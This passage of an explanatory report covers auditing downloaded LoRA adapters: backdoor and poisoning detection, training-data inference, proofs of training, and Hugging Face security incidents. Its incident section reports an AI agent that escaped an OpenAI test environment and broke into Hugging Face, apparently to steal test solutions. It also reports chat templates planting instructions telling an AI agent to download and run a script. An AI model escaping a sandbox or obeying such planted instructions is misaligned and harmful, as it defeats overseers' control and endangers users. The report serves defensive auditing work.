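The two studies also reached different conclusions about what an altered adapter looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the norm was a poor indicator and that concentration in a few directions was a good one. Lelle found the reverse, with most measures of concentration performing close to guessing. The studies used different models and tasks and examined different matrices. Lelle's adapters changed most in the feed-forward part of each layer, which the detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues doesn't read. Most of the public LoRAs in Kliukovkin's survey change that part too.

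### Comparing outputs with the base model

Another behavioural test, from *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, needs no list of phrases. It gives both the base model and the adapted model six ordinary programming tasks with their correct answers. A script lists the tokens that the adapter makes at least twice as likely in several of the tasks. A separate language model then reads this list and a description of what the adapter is meant to do, and decides whether anything looks wrong.

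This comparison caught 41 of 48 altered LoRAs, while a summary of the weights caught none. It also flagged one of 48 clean LoRAs. It worked without the cue because the planted behaviour had slightly changed the model's predictions on ordinary tasks too. However, all the altered LoRAs had the same kind of fault, writing code that contacted the wrong web address, so the result may not hold for faults that change ordinary predictions less.

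The description matters because an unusual change can be intentional. In the same study, the language model reviewed 47 altered models, this time fully fine-tuned ones, using a summary of their weights. It flagged 40 when the description ruled out a change of web address, but only one when the description allowed it. For a hub adapter, the description would have to come from the card, and a dishonest uploader could write one that covers the planted behaviour.

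### False alarms on a hub with 100,000 adapters

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if altered adapters are rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, of which 10 are altered. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all 10 altered adapters, only about 1% of its flags will be correct.

In general, the probability that a flagged adapter is altered is

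$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of adapters that are altered, $t$ is the share of altered adapters that the detector catches and $f$ is its false-positive rate. The table assumes that the detector catches every altered adapter, which is the best case. The 2.2% is the rate that *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* measured when the language model reviewed summaries of 320 clean, fully fine-tuned models and flagged seven.

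| Share of adapters altered | 0.1% false positives | 1% false positives | 2.2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 9% | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 50% | 31% |

Nobody knows what share of adapters have been deliberately altered. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models among 3,273,389 public repositories. This is only a hint, because the scan looked for malicious content in the files, not behaviour trained into the weights.

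If one adapter in 10,000 is altered, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01% for half of the adapters it flags to be altered. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below that, researchers would need to test about 30,000 clean adapters with no false alarms. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 per base model, and Lelle used four to set the main thresholds.

A second test can remove many of the false alarms. If it also has a false-positive rate of 1%, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test, it would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about 10. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a process that first examines the weights, then runs the flagged models and searches for a cue. Repeating the same test is much less useful. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, the language model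 reviewed 31 summaries a second time and did not change any of its verdicts.

A rule that requires both tests to flag an adapter also misses any altered adapter that passes either one. Lelle instead proposes flagging an adapter if either test does, which catches more altered adapters but adds false alarms.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a hub than for a single user. A hub that acted on every flag would either wrongly accuse about 1,000 uploaders or have to investigate them all. For the firm with the complaints, a flagged adapter has only about a 1% chance of being altered, but choosing another file or training its own adapter may still be cheaper than investigating.

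### Adapters made for the test

The researchers made all the altered adapters in these studies themselves, so they knew which ones were altered. But a detector could learn to recognise one laboratory's way of altering adapters and miss others, or it could pick up an unrelated difference between the altered and clean adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets behind their clean adapters, but for the altered ones they list only the type of cue and how much of the training data they altered. Readers therefore can't rule out that the detector partly responds to differences in the ordinary training data.

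*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* used a different language model to propose new kinds of harmful change, then trained models with them. The weight summary had exposed 40 of 47 models with the original fault, but it exposed only 2 of 16 with the new ones.

None of the studies tested adapters made by someone who knew about the detector. Such a maker could try to design an adapter that passes it, and a published threshold or list of phrases would make this easier. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that hiding the change would make the planted behaviour less effective, but they didn't measure by how much. The reported error rates therefore apply only to adapters whose makers didn't try to avoid detection.

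### What the firm can test

None of these studies tested bottleneck adapters or BERT, so the firm has no ready-made threshold for its film-review adapter. It could still use Lelle's method by putting each of 20 varied phrases in front of 60 complaints and counting how often the label changes. It would then repeat the test on the classifier it trained without the adapter. If one phrase changes 40% of the labels with the adapter and 2% without it, the firm should stop using the adapter until it knows why. If no phrase stands out, the adapter may still respond to a cue that the firm didn't test.

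As with bias, testing each adapter alone is not enough if the firm combines several. *LoRango* (2026) showed with image-generating models that two adapters used together can produce unwanted behaviour that neither produces alone.

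## Inferring an adapter's training data and ancestry from the adapter itself

An adapter's card can list the wrong training dataset even if the adapter passes every test for planted behaviour. An engineer checking the card without the uploader's help has only the adapter, its base model and any public datasets. Researchers have used these to recover the general subject of an adapter's training data, and sometimes to distinguish a named dataset from a few alternatives. Nobody has recovered a complete list of the data used to train a stranger's adapter.

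### Guessing the subject

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) tested whether a simple classifier could name the subject of a LoRA's training data. Rane trained 36 LoRAs for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, two on each of 18 public datasets with different random seeds. The datasets covered five domains: medicine, programming, mathematics, non-English text and stories. Rane kept the other training settings the same, including the rank (16), and used 1.5 million tokens of text in all but one early run.

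The classifier used one of three kinds of evidence. The first was 48 statistics about the weights, mainly norms and singular values. The second came from the activations, the model's internal vectors, while it processed 200 neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine." The third was the model's output for the same prompts, including its length, its most common tokens and a sentence-encoding model's representation of its meaning.

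Rane set aside both LoRAs for one dataset, trained a logistic regression on the others and used it to predict the domain of those two. Repeating this for every dataset gave 36 predictions. In a separate task, the classifier had to predict the exact dataset a LoRA was trained on, and its training examples included another LoRA from that dataset.

| Evidence | Domain of an unseen dataset | 95% interval, resampling datasets | Name of a known dataset |
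|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 42% | 19–64% | 100% |
| Activations | 61% | 42–81% | 100% |
| Outputs | 64% | 42–86% | 94% |
| Chance | 20% | | 6% |

Prediction from weights has not been shown to beat chance, which is 20%. The two LoRAs for a dataset share their training examples, so the classifier tends to get both right or both wrong. Resampling whole datasets accounts for this and gives an interval that includes 20%. Treating all 36 predictions as independent would give a narrower interval, from 25% to 58%, which excludes chance. The intervals for activations and outputs stay well above chance, but they are too wide to show which of the two is better.

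The classifier often confused medicine with stories, both of which are English prose, when it used activations. It most often confused programming with mathematics when it used outputs. Generated text without token probabilities also gave 64%. The weight statistics depended heavily on rank. When Rane tried five rank-64 LoRAs, the classifier labelled all of them medical, though only one was.

Naming the known dataset a LoRA was trained on is easier than identifying its domain, because the classifier only has to match the LoRA with another trained on the same dataset. It doesn't have to learn what medical LoRAs, for example, have in common. In a pilot, Rane's classifier appeared to identify domains with 100% accuracy, but it was recognizing individual datasets. The matching LoRAs don't need to share training examples. When Rane trained a third LoRA per dataset on a fresh sample, the classifier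 still named the dataset at least 98% of the time.

This easier task is closer to what the engineer needs, since anyone can train another adapter on the dataset the card names. But a stranger's adapter won't have the same learning rate and training length as the engineer's, whereas Rane's twins shared both. A classifier of this kind also has to pick one of the datasets it was trained to recognize, even if the right one isn't among them.

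The study used one small base model and five domains that are easy to tell apart. Distinguishing film reviews from restaurant reviews would probably be harder. BERT doesn't generate text in the way these tests require, so the engineer would have to use activations for the film-review adapter.

### Measuring the shift in activations

Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, describe a simple way to turn activations into a fingerprint. They run the base model and the adapted model on the same $N$ generic prompts, take the final vector $h$ for each and average the differences:

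$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{\text{adapted}}(x_i) - h_{\text{base}}(x_i)\big)$$

Five prompts were enough, and nobody has to see the training data. To test the method, Xu and colleagues trained 15 LoRAs for each of three base models, with three LoRAs in each of five domains. They scored the grouping with the silhouette, which compares a model's average distance from its own group, $a$, with its average distance from the nearest other group, $b$:

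$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A LoRA at distance 2 from its own group and 5 from the next nearest group scores 0.6. The average score was 0.61 for the activation fingerprints and −0.04 for the raw adapter weights, which did not form groups.

The three LoRAs in each group were trained on separate slices of a single dataset, so the groups are narrower than the word "domain" suggests. The fingerprints may therefore have identified datasets rather than domains, as in Rane's easier task. That would be an advantage for checking a model card. It also helps that when Xu and colleagues trained small reference LoRAs on just 20 examples from each dataset, 13 of the 15 were nearest to the right group.

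Clusters were also less distinct when the LoRAs in a group had different learning rates, with the average silhouette falling to 0.38, and to 0.23 for Qwen. A LoRA trained on a mixture of datasets can look mostly like one trained on a single part of the mixture. A LoRA trained on mathematics and programming together had a similarity of 0.70 to one trained on mathematics alone, but only 0.27 to one trained on programming alone. An auditor who compared it only with a mathematics LoRA could easily conclude that a card listing only mathematics was complete.

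### Dataset size and training objective

An adapter's weights hold some information about its training data. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) estimated the number of images used to train a LoRA for the image generator Stable Diffusion. With fewer images, the model fits each one more closely and the weight changes grow larger. They trained reference LoRAs on image sets of known size, compared the singular values in each layer of a new LoRA with those of the references, and combined the layers' estimates by voting.

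Salama and colleagues' estimate of the number of training images was off by 0.36 images on average for sets of one to six. For sets of 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 images, it was exactly right 86% of the time, against 17% for guessing. That accuracy required 90 reference LoRAs made with the same recipe, though references from a single image collection gave about 80%. An uploader can disrupt the method unintentionally. Adding mirror images during training, a common practice, cut the accuracy from 86% to 60%. The method was tested only on image generators, so an engineer can't readily use it to tell whether an adapter was trained on 500 film reviews or 50,000.

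Singular values describe how strong a change is but not its direction. In *Learning on LoRAs* (2024), a network that worked from singular values could predict how many kinds of object appeared in a LoRA's training images, but not which kinds. Networks that used more of the weights could predict both. Rane's weight statistics also discarded the directions, which may be why they did so poorly.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, included directions and got much better results on a narrower question. Paul made 38 LoRAs for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training some on good answers and others through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in each pair. Paul swapped the preferences in the DPO pairs to favour the worse answer. The swapped pairs concerned harmlessness in one group and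 helpfulness in another.

A logistic regression separated these two groups perfectly (AUC 1.00), although they differed only in which preference data Paul had swapped. In a pilot with six LoRAs, the spread of the singular values separated the groups, but the sizes of the weight changes did not. The classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often a model complied with harmful requests.

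The perfect score comes from five test LoRAs. All the DPO adapters used the same seed and 200 training examples per run, and many differed only in the number of steps, so each test LoRA probably closely resembled some of those used to train the classifier. The comparison between healthy and altered LoRAs is even weaker, because the healthy ones were also trained by a different method.

Paul's test across methods shows that a classifier can fail on adapters made by an unfamiliar method. Paul made ten of the 38 LoRAs without training, by calculating a direction in the activations and writing it into the matrices. The classifier trained on DPO adapters rated all ten as healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. A hub that used such a classifier on strangers' uploads could be confidently wrong.

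### Recovering a family tree

An adapter's ancestry can also reveal something about its training data. If an uploader merged someone else's LoRA into a base model and trained further, the result reflects both datasets, regardless of what the model card lists. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) reconstructs such family trees from the weights of complete models, including merged ones.

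For LoRAs, they infer ancestry from the rank of the difference between two models' matrices. If somebody merges a rank-16 LoRA into a base model, each matrix in the new model differs from the original by a matrix of rank at most 16. If somebody then merges another rank-16 LoRA into the result, the newest model's matrices differ from its parent's by rank at most 16, but from its grandparent's by rank up to 32. For an unrelated model of the same shape, the rank of the difference would normally be in the thousands.

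The difference is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. To determine the order, Horwitz and colleagues use the kurtosis of the weights, which tends to rise during pretraining and fall during fine-tuning. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits both kinds of evidence.

The main test used four sets of 105 image-recognition models, and each set contained five family trees. The method correctly placed every model when the LoRAs had different ranks, 96% of models when the LoRAs all had the same rank, and 83% in a set that mixed LoRA with full fine-tuning. On five published versions of Stable Diffusion, it made one mistake.

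The researchers supplied the method with the number of trees and whether each model came from pretraining or fine-tuning. They also assigned each model a single parent, though a merged model may have several. The method can't directly place a LoRA file that is still separate from its base model. A correct tree shows how models are related, so it helps identify training data only if someone has documented the parent's data.

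### Did the adapter see these examples?

Membership inference starts from a particular example and asks whether a model trained on it. Models usually make smaller errors on text they have trained on, but they also do well on text that is simply easy. An auditor can correct for this by subtracting the adapted model's loss, a measure of its error, from the base model's:

$$s(x) = L_{\text{base}}(x) - L_{\text{adapted}}(x)$$

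A high score means that adapter training improved the model on this example in particular.

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 membership inference methods on LoRAs for three models. For Llama 2 7B after three passes through the data, the best AUCs were 0.77 on news articles, 0.72 on chatbot conversations and 0.78 on medical questions. Comparing with the base model usually helped, and an auditor will normally have access to that model. After ten passes, the best AUC could approach 1.0 because the model had overfitted. The methods worked much less well on LoRAs that altered only the attention matrices, with an AUC of about 0.60 on the news articles.

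An AUC of 0.77 is too low to tell reliably whether one review was in the training data, but combining scores from many reviews can give stronger evidence. If the scores for trained and untrained examples are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.77 means that their averages are about one standard deviation apart. With 100 examples of each, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/100} \approx 0.14$ standard deviations, so the gap is about seven standard errors. Even with an AUC of 0.55, about 570 examples of each would give a gap of three standard errors.

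Dataset inference uses this idea. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) take a set of texts suspected of being in the training data and a second set from the same source that the model has certainly not seen. They use part of each set to learn which membership scores are informative, then compare the remaining parts with a statistical test. On models whose training data was public, the test gave p-values below 0.1 for every collection the models had trained on. It gave no false positives when both sets were new to the model, and it needed about 1,000 texts.

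The second set is hard to get right. Maini and colleagues found that one well-known membership method had an AUC of about 0.7 on Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training, but about 0.5 when both groups came from the same period, because it was detecting the articles' age. When they replaced the older articles with other old articles that the model had never seen, the method still labelled those as training data, again with an AUC of 0.7. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) finds a detectable difference even between randomly divided sets of one author's blog posts, and proposes generating the second set artificially.

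Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, add a way to limit how many documents are wrongly flagged as training data. They compare each document's score with the scores of known non-members. If the score points to membership more strongly than those of all 99 known non-members, for example, the document's p-value is 1/100. A further correction limits the expected share of non-members among the flagged documents. The guarantee holds only if the known non-members are otherwise just like the documents being tested. The method also needs a few labelled examples of both members and non-members, which an auditor may have to get from the developer.

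### Testing the claim "trained on IMDb"

Suppose the engineer finds another adapter for BERT-base whose card lists IMDb as the source dataset. IMDb has 25,000 labelled film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. The engineer could compare this adapter with adapters trained on IMDb and on other candidate datasets.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, tested the closest published version of this procedure. They took five language models that had not seen a dataset, fine-tuned a copy of each on it, and picked out the questions whose answers changed most. If a suspect model answered these questions more like the fine-tuned copies than the originals, they counted it as trained on the dataset. For each of four instruction datasets, the method correctly classified 20 models trained on it and 20 trained on unrelated data. Half of the 20 trained models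 came from lists on Hugging Face, so their training data was known only from what had been declared.

The harder test used models trained on one half of a dataset to see whether the method would wrongly link them to the other half. The method made no mistakes on two datasets but wrongly flagged 2 of 20 independent models on the third and 3 of 20 on the fourth. The most important alternatives to rule out are therefore datasets closely related to the suspected one.

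For the IMDb claim, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Copy what the configuration file gives, such as the base model, the adapter type and its size. The learning rate and the training length are probably missing, so choose several plausible values of each.

2. Pick the rivals. Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2 are close relatives, Yelp has reviews of businesses, and AG News has nothing to do with reviews. A mixture of IMDb and Yelp would show whether the test can notice extra data.

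3. Train ten adapters on each dataset with different seeds and settings. Rane worked within a limit of 30 US dollars for cloud computing, with a base model about seven times the size of BERT-base, so the cost should be modest.

4. Run every adapter on the same few hundred neutral sentences and compute its fingerprint as Xu and colleagues do.

5. Remove one reference adapter at a time and see whether the others identify its dataset. If IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes adapters are often confused here, the test can't tell them apart in the download either.

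6. Compare the download with each group.

The results might look like these invented ones, where 1 means that two fingerprints point in the same direction:

| Reference adapters | Download's similarity to the group average | Range for the group's own members |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.81 | 0.74–0.90 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.70 | 0.76–0.91 |
| Yelp | 0.62 | 0.75–0.92 |
| AG News | 0.15 | 0.78–0.93 |

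The download fits in with the IMDb adapters and lies outside every other group. The test's error rates determine how much this should raise the engineer's confidence. If the test recognises every IMDb adapter and wrongly matches 15% of adapters trained on close relatives, as in Zhou and colleagues' worst case, a match multiplies the odds that the card is right by 1/0.15, or about 6.7. If the engineer began with odds of 4 to 1, the probability rises from 80% to about 96%.

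If the download includes the uploader's head, a membership test can add evidence. The engineer compares the adapter's loss on IMDb's training reviews with its loss on the test reviews. No film appears in both halves, so the losses differ slightly even for an adapter trained on neither. The engineer can measure that difference with the Yelp adapters and subtract it. The signal may be weak, because a classifier learns one label per review, whereas Ran and colleagues' models learned to write text. There would also be no gap to find if the uploader trained on both halves.

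An alternative for classifiers is *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026), which measures how strongly a classifier links each of many keywords with each label, such as "unpredictable" with praise. It then correlates these measurements with those from a reference model trained only on the suspect dataset. The method had the best average result of those the researchers compared, on datasets for recognising emotions, writers' native languages and sections of medical papers. It did best when the datasets had clearly different vocabularies. The classifier and the reference model must have the same design and labels, and someone still has to choose the threshold for a match.

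A match would show that the downloaded adapter behaves more like the engineer's IMDb adapters than like the other adapters in the comparison. It could still have been trained on a film-review dataset that the engineer didn't include, or on other data as well as IMDb. If the uploader had added 250 reviews with a secret phrase and false labels, those reviews would make up 1% of the data and might barely change the fingerprint. The comparison is also poor at detecting a few changed labels or an earlier round of training on something else.

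A match could fail even if the uploader told the truth, because an unusual learning rate, shortened reviews or training that stopped early could move the fingerprint out of the range. If the downloaded adapter fits none of the groups, it makes sense to ask the uploader for the training script.

### Proofs that need the uploader's help

If the uploader cooperates, the engineer can check how the training produced the weights. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a training transcript that contains the data in order, the code and settings, the random seed and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A verifier reruns the training between some of the checkpoints and sees whether the results match the saved weights.

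Two further checks make a transcript harder to fake. The uploader has to commit to the seed in advance, so they can't search for a convenient one afterwards. The verifier also checks how well each checkpoint fits the listed data. A model normally fits examples it has just trained on slightly better than examples still to come, so a checkpoint without this advantage is suspicious.

Spot checks can miss a small falsehood. If one of 100 stretches of training is false and the verifier reruns ten, the chance of catching it is 10%. With five false stretches, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 42%. Verifiers of large models have little choice but to spot-check because rerunning all the training takes so much compute, but an adapter takes little enough that a verifier can rerun every stretch. The checkpoints also need little storage. The small BERT adapter's weights take up 3.5 megabytes,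 and a common training method keeps two extra numbers per weight, so 100 full checkpoints take up about one gigabyte.

Rerunning the training exactly is hard because different graphics chips, and sometimes the same chip on separate runs, add numbers in a different order and round them differently. These small discrepancies grow over thousands of steps. The verifier can keep them small by starting each stretch from the uploader's own checkpoint, but still has to allow some tolerance, and a dishonest uploader can try to hide changes within it. The verifier also needs the same data and software versions. Many uploaders will have kept neither the seed nor the checkpoints, so this kind of proof mostly suits future adapters.

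A transcript also reveals the data to the verifier. This isn't a problem for IMDb, but a company that trained on its customers' messages couldn't share them. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Two systems with almost the same name apply this method to LoRA. *ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) lets somebody show that a secret LoRA works with a given base model. Checking takes one to two seconds per altered matrix, or about four to eight minutes for a LoRA that alters 224 matrices. The proof does not cover the training data. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers the fine-tuning itself, including each update to the weights.

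Proofs of training are slow to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, although checking the proof took a fraction of a second. At that rate, proving the 1,500 steps of the marine-engineering LoRA would take about 16 days, without allowing for its much larger base model. Newer systems designed for LoRA may be faster, since most of the weights stay frozen.

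Such a proof ties the adapter to a commitment, a short code calculated from the training data. If the dataset is public, as IMDb is, anyone can calculate the code and confirm that it matches. If the dataset is private, the proof shows only that the uploader used the data that produced the code. Outsiders can't inspect the examples, which could still be mislabelled, biased or planted.

For a small adapter trained on public data, the simplest way to prove how it was trained is to publish the training script and let users run it. An engineer who runs it also gets a new adapter of known provenance, which they can use instead of the download.

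## Incident reports from model hubs and what a signature can prove

A user who doesn't retrain an adapter has to trust the account that published it and the hub that stores it. In 2026 attackers repeatedly abused that trust on Hugging Face, mostly by uploading malicious programs disguised as models. None of the incidents described here involved an adapter, but they matter to adapter users, who download from the same hub with much of the same software.

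Malicious code runs on the user's computer, for instance to steal passwords. Harmful learned behaviour is different because it is stored in the weights and can do harm only through what the model outputs.

### Fake models that run code

Some models need Python code that Hugging Face's library doesn't include, so a repository can supply its own. The library runs this code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option.

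*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a campaign that relied on this option. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, disguised as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The most popular one, which had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, contained only a script that installed software to mine cryptocurrency for the attacker, and no model. Hugging Face's scanners missed the script because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and it was neither. Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared a few days later.

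In November the company JFrog traced a similar attack to an AI agent. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent published a supposedly fine-tuned model, "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", whose files held a password stealer instead of weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run set off the stealer, which sent the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account published a second fake, and the hub gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog knew of no victims.

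A detailed model card and a high download count are weak evidence that a file is genuine. In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that copied the original model card almost word for word and included a script that downloaded and ran malware on Windows computers. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, though The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that somebody had inflated the numbers.

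Adapter users could run into this kind of code through the base model. Some loading commands automatically download the base model listed in the adapter's configuration file. If that file points to a malicious repository and the user has switched on `trust_remote_code`, the attacker's code will run even if the adapter contains only numbers.

### A trojan behind the weights

The five malicious models in Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face used a different method. All were complete language models in GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own computer. Together they were downloaded 2,428 times.

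Two of the models had a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control, attached after the weights. Software that loads GGUF files never reads that far, so the trojan did nothing by itself. The attacker tried to get users to run it through the chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the templates were clean when the account uploaded the models. On 26 November the attacker changed the templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command. Pasting that command into PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, would unpack and start the trojan.

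The other three models had no trojan. If the user's message contained "What is", their templates added a false instruction that told an AI agent to download and run a script.

In all five cases, the attack changed the model's output without any training. Düzgün published a tool that removes the hidden bytes and the bad template and leaves the weights unchanged. Such a tool can't remove behaviour that an adapter has learned, because that behaviour is spread through the same weights that make the adapter useful.

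Similar tricks could work with adapters. llama.cpp, a popular program for GGUF files, also accepts LoRAs in that format. Training software often saves a copy of the chat template next to a LoRA, and a user who loads the template from that folder gets whatever the uploader put there. But a hidden program would be easier to notice in an adapter. The trojan took up 11.47 megabytes, which is negligible in a model of several gigabytes but would make a 3.5-megabyte adapter more than four times as large.

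### The July 2026 intrusion

An attacker who broke into the hub itself could replace a trusted uploader's files. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agent's hacking skills, and the agent escaped from the test environment, apparently to steal the solutions to the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications hosted on the site. The company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with the test, and no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. The disclosures therefore give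 adapter users no reason to think that the agent altered their files.

These findings depend on the records Hugging Face examined. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the agent had obtained write permissions, although the company found no unauthorised software change that reached users. A user who had recorded an adapter's hash before July could have checked that file without relying on the company's investigation.

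### Abandoned names and stolen tokens

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. In 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted account and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that still used the address would then download the new model without warning. Unit 42 demonstrated the attack with complete models on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

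Adapters have an extra weakness because their configuration files refer to base models by address. Suppose an adapter names `small-lab/bert-reviews` as its base, and the lab later deletes its account. If someone else registers `small-lab` and uploads another model of the same shape under the same name, the adapter will load into it. The classifier may then give different answers even though the adapter file hasn't changed.

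Attackers can also take over an account that is still in use. An access token is a secret code that lets a program act for an account, and people sometimes publish theirs by mistake. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in December 2023 Lasso Security found exposed tokens for more than 600 accounts, some of them owned by organisations such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. A thief with a token that allows uploads can replace an adapter under its real owner's name.

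### What safetensors prevents

The older format for saving weights, pickle, stores a list of steps for rebuilding an object in Python. A step can call almost any function, so loading a pickle file can start a program. ReversingLabs found attackers using pickle files on Hugging Face to spread malware. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* described another fake Qwen2, a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine.

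A safetensors file contains no such steps. It begins with the length of its header. The header lists each matrix's name, number type, shape and position, and the numbers follow. The loader copies the numbers into memory without running any code. It also rejects a file with leftover bytes, as Düzgün notes, so an attacker can't append a trojan. If the header of a BERT adapter describes 894,528 four-byte numbers, exactly 3,578,112 bytes must follow it.

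The safetensors format can't distinguish good weights from bad ones. If the original adapter has a weight of 0.20 and a tampered version has −0.20 in the same place, both files are valid and load safely. A bias learned from film reviews or a response to a secret phrase is a pattern in thousands of such weights. Safetensors also doesn't cover the other files in the folder, such as Python scripts and chat templates.

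Many older adapters, including some on AdapterHub, are still `.bin` pickle files. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the library that usually loads them, has by default accepted only weights and other simple data from such files. ThreatRoundup notes that this setting blocks the pickle files in JFrog's case. A firm can load an old adapter once with this setting on a machine that holds no passwords, then save it as safetensors.

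Hugging Face has a bot that offers to convert uploaders' pickle files. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how researchers used a malicious model to impersonate the bot. They could then have proposed changes to other people's repositories in its name and replaced their models. The replacement file could have been technically safe but contained someone else's weights.

### Is there a known case of a harmful language-model adapter?

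The reports above don't describe any adapter trained to mislabel certain messages. The investigators were looking for malicious code, hidden bytes and poisoned templates, so they probably would not have noticed one.

The closest example is a demonstration that used a complete model rather than an adapter. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered normally on other subjects. The company uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a false identity, using the misspelt account name "EleuterAI", then announced what it had done. The upload contained no malware for a scanner to detect.

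Models with openly removed safeguards are common. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 in July with tags indicating this change. An uploader can also distribute the same kind of change as a LoRA. Such a model may help people do harm, but the uploader discloses the change on its page, so it poses a different problem from a film-review adapter with a hidden fault. The study by Africa and colleagues shows that harmful adapters also exist for image generators.

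### Pinning a commit

Hugging Face keeps every version of a repository and gives each one an identifier called a commit. A user can ask for a particular version instead of the latest:

```
PeftModel.from_pretrained(
    base_model,
    "some-uploader/film-reviews",
    revision="<full commit identifier>",
)
```

To pin an adapter, the engineer copies the commit identifier of the version the firm tested and puts it in the loading command. If the uploader or a thief later changes the repository, the firm's software still downloads the old version. If the account disappears and a stranger takes its name, the download fails because the stranger's repository doesn't contain that commit.

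Pinning protects against later changes, provided Hugging Face keeps and delivers the right files, but it does not help if the pinned version was already bad. Anyone who pinned one of the trojan models on 25 November would have avoided the template with instructions for starting the trojan, but the trojan would still have been in the file.

The firm should pin the base model's commit separately in its own code. A LoRA's configuration file has a `revision` field for the base model's version, but uploaders can leave it empty.

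### Comparing a file hash

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, the usual method, produces 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

The engineer calculates the adapter's hash on the day of testing and stores it where neither the uploader nor the hub can change it. Before each later use, the firm's software recalculates the hash and compares the two. A match proves that the file is the one the engineer tested, without anyone having to trust the hub. The check catches damaged downloads, replaced files and tampering at the hub.

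A hash from the uploader's own page is much less useful, because a thief who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. The engineer also needs to hash the configuration file, because changing its scaling constant from 16 to 128 would multiply a LoRA's update to the weights by eight without altering the weight file.

Hashes can also identify known malicious files. After Hugging Face had disabled the five repositories from Düzgün's scan, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) compared one file's published hash with that of a model on Ollama, another model hub. The hashes matched, so it was the same malicious file, and it had been downloaded 173 times from Ollama. An attacker can evade this kind of search by changing one byte, and a blocklist can only include files that somebody has already found.

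### Signing a model

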